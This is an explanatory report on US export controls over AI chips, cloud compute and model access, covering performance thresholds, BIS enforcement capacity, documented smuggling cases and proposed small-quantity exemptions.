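# Tracking small sales of AI chips, cloud computing and model access under export controls

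## What export controls cover and why small sales are hard to follow

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may receive them. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products that also have military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly to keep companies based in China from gathering enough computing power to build the most capable models.

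AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell. Officials who want to know where they end up can look fairly closely at orders that fill whole data centers. It is much less clear what they should do about a university that buys one server, a start-up that rents a few chips for a weekend, or a customer who pays monthly to use a finished model. Each of these transactions is trivial alone, but a determined buyer can make many of them.

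### Exports, licenses and the agency in charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use goods. They apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore ships an American server to Thailand. An in-country transfer gives it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, as when one Malaysian company sells its chips to another. According to *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026), a legal guide for data center companies, none of these requires payment, and emailing a technical file can count as an export.

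A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. Most everyday goods don't need one. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, whether an item needs a license depends on its technical classification, the country it is going to, who will use it and what for. BIS may judge an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which applicants can rarely overcome. It can also publish a license exception, which lets exporters skip the application if they meet stated conditions. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications, with an average wait of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

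Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) traces the rule to 1959, during the Cold War, and describes its revival in 2013 and 2014 for military and satellite uses in China and a version aimed at the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Since chip designers and factories everywhere depend on American software and equipment, the version for advanced computing covers nearly every advanced AI chip. If the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes such a chip for a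 Chinese customer, the sale needs a U.S. license even though neither company is American. The chip remains subject to the EAR each time it is resold.

### When a chip counts as advanced

Chips differ so much in power that simply counting them would tell an official little. The EAR therefore use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

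A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

Take Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates its main server version at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip performs about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates, and 2 × 494.7 × 16 comes to roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the answer is the same. (Sales material often shows double the speed, on the assumption that the chip can skip over zeros in the data.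 The EAR disregard that.)

TPP adds up across chips, which makes it useful for tracking many small sales. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a thousand have about 15.8 million. Dividing any total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000, counts as roughly 2.3. TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, and both affect how useful a collection of hardware is. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but runs large models faster because its memory is larger and faster.

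The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) sets the thresholds at which a chip becomes controlled. It uses both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Category in the EAR | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | any |
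| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A computer that contains a listed chip falls into a parallel category, so a seller can't avoid the controls by shipping the chip inside a server. According to *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, BIS added the density test because companies could otherwise match one restricted chip by wiring together many small ones. Buyers can similarly split a large purchase into many small orders.

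A chip above these thresholds needs a license for China, Macau and a changing list of other countries. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a further threshold that determines how it reviews applications. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200, now get case-by-case review when shipped directly from the United States to China. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do reexports to China of any chip in the stricter category.

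### Buying, renting and paying for answers

A company that wants computing power can buy chips, rent them, or pay to use a model that somebody else has trained.

The basic unit of a purchase is one chip, although chips are mostly sold in servers of eight. The buyer gets a physical object that it can move, lend or resell.

Cloud providers rent out chips by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. A bill for 8,760 chip-hours could mean one chip for a year or 8,760 chips for an hour, so a provider that looks only at the total cannot tell a small user from one running a very large cluster. Customers can use the chips from another country. BIS has generally not treated such remote use as an export of the chips, so Chinese companies have been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import. The legal guide cites a report that the Shanghai company INF Tech used 2,304 of Nvidia's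 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian telecom company. A November 2026 rule, which Morrison Foerster outlines in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), now requires a license for chips that will remotely supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of that rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" where the agency used to write "AI". "Super Intelligence" and "SI" now appear in US documents in place of the older term, but the hardware categories are the same.

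Paying to use a finished model gives the customer the least direct access of these arrangements. The customer sends text or images over the internet and receives answers, but never handles the chips or the model's parameters. Developers usually charge per million tokens, which are fragments of words. Ordinary users tend to pay a monthly subscription instead.

In any of these markets, a small lot is a sale, rental or subscription that falls below the limit at which stricter checks begin. Each rule sets its own limit. In practice, small lots differ from large ones in how little evidence they leave. Thousands of chips need a building, a power contract, cooling equipment and usually a lender. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to verify that a customer's power, cooling and floor space match its order, and BIS listed a mismatch between them as a warning sign in May 2025. This check works well for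 an order of 2,000 chips but reveals almost nothing about an order of eight, which draw some ten kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary office's server room.

### Many chips and few inspectors

Nvidia and its competitors sell millions of advanced AI chips each year, and a single H100 removed from its server fits in a shoebox. The manufacturer knows its first customer, often a server maker or distributor, but may never learn about the third or fourth. Export controls prohibit some resales as well as some exports, but a resale can take place abroad between two foreign companies, and someone has to investigate on site to find it.

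BIS monitors exported goods through end-use checks. Analysts in the United States pick out risky shipments or buyers from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. An export control officer, usually posted to an American embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. Analysts rate the result favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer could not get in or could not find the item, unverified.

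The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 54 before issuing a license and 1,786 after shipment. The total was over 1,400 in fiscal 2024, according to the findings in a bill amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), and roughly 1,000 in 2021. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to laboratory equipment, so only some of them involve AI chips.

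The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one check for every 10,300 shipments. This is loose supervision, though the ratio makes coverage look worse than it is because the total includes all American goods, most of which were presumably harmless.

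BIS has a small enforcement staff. In July, agency head Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, and described its resources as "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He was asking for an increase to $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for fiscal 2027. BIS as a whole has a fiscal 2026 budget of $235 million, according to the trade lawyers at Torres Trade Law. It has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). A committee bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million if enacted.

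A rough estimate shows how many checks the extra officials could make. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks, or some 1,600. The House Rules Committee text puts the number of these officers in 2025 at 11, so each made nearly 150 visits. At that rate, 65 officials would make fewer than 10,000 visits a year, for all products in all countries. A visit to a small buyer takes about as much work as a visit to a large data center, but it accounts for eight chips, while the data center visit can account for thousands.

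Money is probably not the only constraint. The Senate investigators concluded that BIS lacked the funds for enough checks and noted that its core computer systems dated from 2006. They called its funding since 2010 "mostly stagnant," but GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that it roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 while positions rose from 403 to 585. The agency has not always finished the checks it chose to make. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in the tracking system, and that officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the inspector general's auditors. The 23 checks concerned goods worth about $1.75 million in all, an average of some $76,000, so BIS does sometimes select small shipments for inspection and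 then lose track of them.

In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025) criticizes BIS for mostly investigating violations after they have happened. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, suggests lending the agency about ten analysts from the intelligence services to map smuggling routes and shell companies. That would help BIS decide where to send its officers, but they would still need to visit each small buyer.

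### Why small sales get light treatment, and why they still matter

Given those limits, it makes sense for governments to regulate small sales lightly. Most buyers of a single server are legitimate, such as university departments, hospitals and software firms. Requiring a license application for each sale would delay buyers by weeks, add to the about 30,500 applications officials already handle each year, and catch very few smugglers. A single server with eight H100s also poses little danger, because developers train the leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

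Buyers can stockpile chips, so small purchases add up. A buyer who places 125 orders for eight H100s each, under different company names over a year or two, ends up with 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, the same as from a single purchase that would have drawn close attention. Cloud customers can't store rented chip-hours, but they can save a partly trained model and continue training it under another account. A developer who buys access to a finished model can collect a large number of its answers and use them to train a model of its own.

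Accumulating chips through small orders also has drawbacks for the buyer. Scattered chips are of little use for training a large model until someone gathers them and links them with fast networking equipment. They then need a building and power supply that make a large installation easy to notice. Middlemen take a cut of every order, and each extra order gives a seller another chance to become suspicious. A well-funded smuggler may therefore prefer big orders as long as they get through. In the largest chip case so far, which the Bureau of Industry and Security helped investigate, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

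## How controlled chips have been diverted in small and large orders

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid, after a sale that looked lawful. Most public information about diverted AI chips comes from American criminal charges and from reporters who have talked to sellers in China. Neither is very solid evidence, because most of the charges have not reached a verdict and sellers may advertise chips they don't have. The charges described below are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them.

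### The resale market in China

In June 2023, two vendors in Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen, told Reuters they could supply small numbers of Nvidia's A100 for about $20,000 each, roughly double the usual price. The A100 preceded the H100 and has a little under a third of its computing power. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the think tank IAPS, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent" and warned that it might grow. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a collection of cases that the research group Epoch AI compiled from indictments and press investigations, lists small sellers such as a Shenzhen merchant with 60 A100s and a college student with six.

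By 2024 the market was larger. As Epoch AI recounts, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising online that July, many offering dozens of chips a month. A month later the *New York Times* counted nearly 100 stores. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that a search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have been listing the same chips.

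The best evidence for 2025 covers only a few months. In April the United States began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and Chinese buyers turned to smuggled hardware. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips reached China illegally between April and July, with one reseller, Gate of the Era, handling nearly $400 million of it. Epoch AI found too little reporting to say whether the number of vendors rose or fell during 2025, and assumed there were between 20 and 200. It also could not tell whether gray-market sales recovered after the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, which helps explain why reporters could find vendors.

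A small sale in Shenzhen is weak evidence of how the chips left the lawful supply chain, because a smuggler can bring in a thousand servers and sell them one at a time. The *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company, as popular on the black market, and some may have come from the very large scheme that prosecutors later described. To learn the size of the original orders, one has to look at the diversion cases.

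### Repeated modest shipments

The clearest case of many modest shipments is ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. Federal agents arrested its two operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, in August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without a license between October 2022 and July 2025. They founded the company shortly after the license requirement began.

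Export and business records showed that ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These firms move goods for others and have no obvious use for AI chips. None of them paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including one payment of $1 million in January 2024. The complaint also says that ALX falsely labeled a shipment in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 1,600 H100s, which would make the average shipment around 76 chips, or nine or ten servers.

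ALX got past the paperwork stage of export control, in which the exporter declares what it is shipping and who will receive it. Comparing the recipients with the payers would have exposed the mismatch, but the recipients appear in export filings and the payers in bank records. The Justice Department did not say what first drew investigators to the company. When they searched its office, they seized phones containing messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the law.

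The Florida case involved fewer, larger shipments. In November 2025 prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 carried a total of 400 A100s (equivalent to about 126 H100s). Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The group received $3.89 million by wire from China.

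The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction. The defendants found customers in China first and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, according to Fortune (2025). A sale from one American company to another needs no export license, so the license requirement applied only when the chips left the country, and by then the group had prepared false paperwork and fake contracts. A know-your-customer check, in which the seller asks who the buyer is and what it will do with the product, should have caught a realtor buying AI chips. But the check depends on the seller's honesty, and Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied some of the chips, was allegedly part of the conspiracy.

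### Single large orders

Other smugglers have tried to buy in bulk from the start. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Kozlowskyj (2026) reports in *AI Chip Smuggling* that the order was for 750 servers worth about $170 million and that the defendants signed false certifications that the equipment was not going to China. Such a certification is the buyer's own promise, so a seller who accepts it without further inquiry has done little to verify where the equipment is going.

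Singapore has a large case too. Police there arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, as CNAS notes.

A large order can attract scrutiny. A broker who called himself William arranged to send 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. Such a visit can confirm that the servers are in place on a given day, but the buyer can move them afterwards.

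### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York opened a $2.5 billion case against three people connected to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they used a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to buy servers containing Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips in 2024 and 2025.

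Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The pace increased, and in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China this way. The Justice Department did not give the number of shipments.

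*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the scheme got past several checks inside Super Micro. To get the sales approved, the defendants and Company-1 supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user. As the purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang managed access to the sites and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When the staff wanted to know whether Company-1 had room for all the machines, they were given false leases. This defeated a check that lawyers recommend for large sales, which is to compare the order with the customer's data center space.

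The defendants used thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real product, for the physical inspections. They displayed them in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, moved the stickers to the replicas and their boxes, and packed everything up again. Surveillance cameras recorded them. An inspector who only counted boxes or compared the serial numbers with a sales list would have found nothing wrong. To detect the replicas, an inspector would have had to switch a server on or examine the parts inside. In their announcement, prosecutors described the relabeling as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say whether it worked.

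It is also unclear what led investigators to the case. Company-1's growing purchases raised suspicion inside Super Micro, but that suspicion did not stop the sales in time. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. Its independent directors opened an investigation.

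On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that the group diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly placed orders through companies he owned to hide who the orders were for, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

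### Nvidia's statements and the Megaspeed dispute

Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of these cases. For years the company maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, "once professed certainty" about this, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. After the ALX arrests in August 2025, Nvidia said that it sells mainly through established partners who ensure compliance, and that diverted chips would get no support or updates (TechCentral.ie, 2025). That reply covers Nvidia's own sales but not what happens when a later owner resells the chips.

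Huang changed his position on smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted by Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgment of smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

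Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may include chips that Megaspeed diverted, but it may also include chips in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

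Nvidia's executives disagree about some details of its sales to Megaspeed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, the general counsel, dated a halt in sales to October 2025, after Megaspeed denied Nvidia staff access to a site in Malaysia. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June. Huang told House members that Nvidia believed it knew where every chip it had sold to Megaspeed was, but Teter said that Nvidia's products have no built-in tracking. Because Megaspeed refused inspections, Huang's belief is hard to accept without further evidence. Nvidia eventually stopped supplying Megaspeed because of the refusal, but only after Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of hardware.

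### Do small lots carry most of the diverted computing power?

On the documented cases, no. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, grouped by size, looks like this:

| Alleged cases | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | 40% |
| Five cases of 2,000 to 10,000 chips | about 24,800 | about 24,800 | 9% |
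| Five cases of fewer than 2,000 chips | about 3,800 | about 3,500 | 1% |

The bottom row contains ALX, Janford, the Shenzhen merchant, the student, and Hao Global. Hao Global diverted 1,776 H100s according to a plea deal, which makes its figure one of the better established in the table. Some of the larger figures are much less certain. Epoch AI had to guess the mix of chips in the Super Micro servers, and it treats the amount that reached China as anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion. The Megaspeed figure is the disputed gap in the count. But excluding Megaspeed only raises the share of the smallest cases to about 2 percent.

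These totals are for whole schemes, each of which can consist of many orders. Company-1 presumably placed several orders, but it placed them under one name with one manufacturer, so anyone adding up its purchases would have seen a very large customer. Super Micro's compliance staff did see one, but they were deceived about where the servers went. Prosecutors do not allege order splitting in any of the announcements. Order splitting means dividing a purchase among several orders, buyers, dates or sites to keep each part below a limit. Shao's companies come closest, but prosecutors say their purpose was to hide the customer. The license requirement for China applies even to a single chip, so keeping shipments small gives a smuggler a better chance of being ignored but no legal exemption.

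The larger problem with the table is that it includes only schemes that investigators and reporters have found, and they are more likely to find big ones. A $2.5 billion scheme involves audits, leases, warehouses and many people who might talk. Prosecutors with limited staff also have good reason to take the biggest cases first. Among small smugglers, repeat offenders are easier to catch, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, as it did at ALX. Someone who carries six chips through an airport only once will probably never appear in any such table.

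This bias would reverse the result only if investigators were more than about 80 times better at finding large schemes than small ones, because the cases of 2,000 chips or more contain about 80 times as much computing power as the smaller cases. At that threshold, if investigators had found 80 percent of the volume in large schemes, they would have found only 1 percent of the volume in small ones. Epoch AI's median guess for detection overall is 25 percent. If that were the rate for large schemes, the rate for small ones would have to be about 0.3 percent.

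The resale market allows a crude estimate of how many chips are diverted in small lots. If each of the 70 distributors found in 2024 sold 50 chips a month, together they would sell 42,000 a year, or 84,000 over two years. Even if all of those chips were H100s that had left the lawful supply chain in small lots, they would total less than a third of the roughly 277,000 H100-equivalents in the larger documented cases. Some vendors sold far more than 50 a month, but they are also the most likely to have had a bulk supplier.

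Some evidence of smuggling doesn't depend on prosecutions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a mismatch in trade statistics consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. This supports the view that the trade is large, but national totals cannot show whether the chips traveled in a few large shipments or many small ones. The resale reports also leave out chips that Chinese companies import for themselves without a broker, which Epoch AI guesses are about a fifth of the total.

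Large orders by false buyers have probably accounted for most of the diverted computing power so far, and small lots have been a secondary channel of uncertain size. When CNAS modeled smuggling in 2024, it treated the two as separate routes, with shell companies buying modest quantities from resellers in third countries and real cloud companies acting as fronts for large purchases from server makers. Because both routes supply the same customers, some will likely turn to resellers if prosecutions and tougher inspections make the cloud route riskier. Small lots could then account for a larger share.

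## Setting the size below which a sale gets lighter treatment

How attractive small lots are to a smuggler depends partly on the size threshold below which a sale gets lighter treatment. Since the start of 2025 the United States has drafted two such thresholds for AI chips, and neither is in force. As of December 2026, whether a chip needs an export license depends on the type of chip, its destination and who owns the buyer, but apparently not on the quantity. The abandoned thresholds still matter because anyone who tries again to exempt small sales will face the same choices.

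### Choosing a unit, a period and a buyer

A dollar threshold is the easiest to administer, since every invoice and customs form already lists a price. But price is a poor guide to computing power, which gets cheaper with each generation of chips, and a seller and buyer who trust each other can record a false price. A chip count is harder to fake because an inspector can open the crates and count. However, it treats all chips alike, even though Nvidia's recent ones have about twelve times the rated computing power of its A100 from 2020. Total processing performance (TPP) accounts for this difference. Sellers have to look up each model's rating, but TPP comes closest to measuring what officials want to restrict.

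A limit can also be set as a share of other shipments. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires that a product's total shipments to China and Macau be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there. This kind of cap adjusts automatically when a new chip comes out, but it covers all Chinese buyers together, so it can't distinguish a small purchase from a large one.

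The period a limit covers matters because chips last for years. A limit per order doesn't stop a buyer from ordering every week. A yearly limit is stricter, but a buyer who takes the full amount for five years will have bought five times the limit, and most of those chips will still work. If the limit follows the calendar year, the buyer can also take one allowance in December and the next in January. A rolling twelve-month total would prevent that. Limiting how many chips a buyer may hold at any time would also prevent stockpiling, but someone would have to track the chips that buyers sell or scrap as well as those they buy.

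Regulators also have to decide whose transactions count toward the limit. A buyer can get around a per-seller limit by using several sellers, and a per-recipient limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reporting that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places where no license was necessary. This is why the chip rules depend on the location of a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, as well as the buyer's own location.

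### What lighter treatment can mean

Under the lightest treatment, the seller ships without a license and without notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance. License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) works this way. BIS made it available for specified chips going to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns, and for transfers within China. A companion exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), covers shipments to China and other arms-embargoed countries, but the seller must notify BIS beforehand so that it can object.

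Neither exception has a size limit. In August 2026 they covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as top gaming cards, and the weaker data center chips in category 3A090.b, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the government's catalog of controlled items. A buyer of a thousand eligible gaming cards therefore gets the same treatment as a buyer of one, while an H100 doesn't qualify in any quantity.

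Officials could also keep the license requirement and promise small buyers a quick decision. The agency could still refuse a license, but the applicant would save only time and the agency would save very little work.

Even a full exception removes only the need to apply for a license. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists circumstances in which no exception applies, such as when a party to the sale is on the Unverified List, where BIS puts companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. A small buyer who turns away an inspector can end up on that list and lose the lighter treatment. BIS can also revoke an exception without notice, stop a shipment, or order a carrier to unload it at the next port.

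### Limits in dollars

The EAR have had an exception for low-value goods since 1996. Under License Exception LVS (§ 740.3), a seller can ship a controlled item without a license if the order is below a dollar limit, which varies by entry on the control list. The limit is $500 for certain shotgun parts, for example, and $3,000 for some ammunition parts. The exception covers only shipments to Country Group B, a long list of destinations that excludes China and Russia.

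Section 740.3, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts several ways around the limit. The value of an order is its selling price or the usual American market price, whichever is higher, so a seller can't get under the limit by undercharging. One recipient can't receive more than twelve times the limit in a calendar year under any one catalog entry, even if the goods pass through several middlemen. For an item with a $3,000 limit, the yearly maximum is $36,000. The section also bans splitting an order to get under the limit.

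The license exception for limited-value shipments (LVS) doesn't cover even a single AI chip, because the control list entry for these chips, 3A090, gives the LVS limit as "N/A". A dollar limit in the usual range would make little difference, since an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

A second dollar limit exempts small shipments from the electronic declaration that American exporters normally file, which states what they are shipping, to whom and at what value. The Foreign Trade Regulations, which the Census Bureau administers, waive the declaration when the goods under one tariff classification in a shipment are worth $2,500 or less. An exporter who needs a license has to file however little the goods are worth.

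The waiver can apply to cheap components, but an honest exporter could not use it for an H100, even when shipping to a country where no license is needed. In principle, then, every such chip exported from the United States leaves a record. These records have two large gaps. A smuggler can declare a false value or description, as prosecutors say ALX Solutions did with a mislabeled shipment. Also, the filing covers only goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may never appear in American export data.

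### License Exception LPP

BIS set its only size limit designed for AI chips in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country. That would have covered every university and hospital abroad, so BIS added several exceptions, including one for small quantities, called Low Processing Performance (LPP).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* allowed exports and reexports of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year "directly to a single ultimate consignee". The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, not a shipper or reseller along the way. The limit equals about 1,700 H100s, which is presumably how BIS arrived at the figure.

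According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, the limit was supposed to be "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That was a fair description of 1,700 H100s. The notice attached conditions:

- The chips could not go to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo.
- Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors.
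- It did not cover in-country transfers, so a buyer who wanted to pass the chips to a neighbor needed some other permission.
- Exporters had to enter the code C75 in their electronic declarations.
- Buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the yearly limit.

These conditions suited the problem reasonably well. The code would have let BIS identify LPP shipments from the United States and add them up by recipient. Excluding distributors kept the chain between maker and user short, but it also made the exception useless to many real small customers, who tend to buy servers from a local reseller. The duty to report depended on the buyer's honesty, and a buyer planning to exceed the allowance by using a second name had no reason to report having used it up under the first.

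The texts were also inconsistent about which countries qualified. Under the notice, LPP was available for every destination except Macau and the arms-embargoed group. But the general restrictions on exceptions, as eCFR displayed them in July 2026, did not list LPP among the exceptions available for AI chips going to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia.

Nobody had to resolve this, because BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes more than a year in which the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. In August 2026 the catalog still listed a worldwide license requirement for AI chips and an LPP exception to it, and the rule of November 19,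 2026, removed both.

### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration's draft replacement from March 2026, which the Commerce Department has since withdrawn, offered simpler treatment for purchases of fewer than about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The seller would have had to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have had to run software that prevented them from being linked into clusters.

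The software condition is meant to stop a smuggler from linking chips from separate small lots to train a large model. If it worked reliably, the exact size limit would matter much less, because a smuggler who collected ten small lots still wouldn't have a training cluster. The smuggler could still use the chips to run finished models, which mostly doesn't require linking thousands of them.

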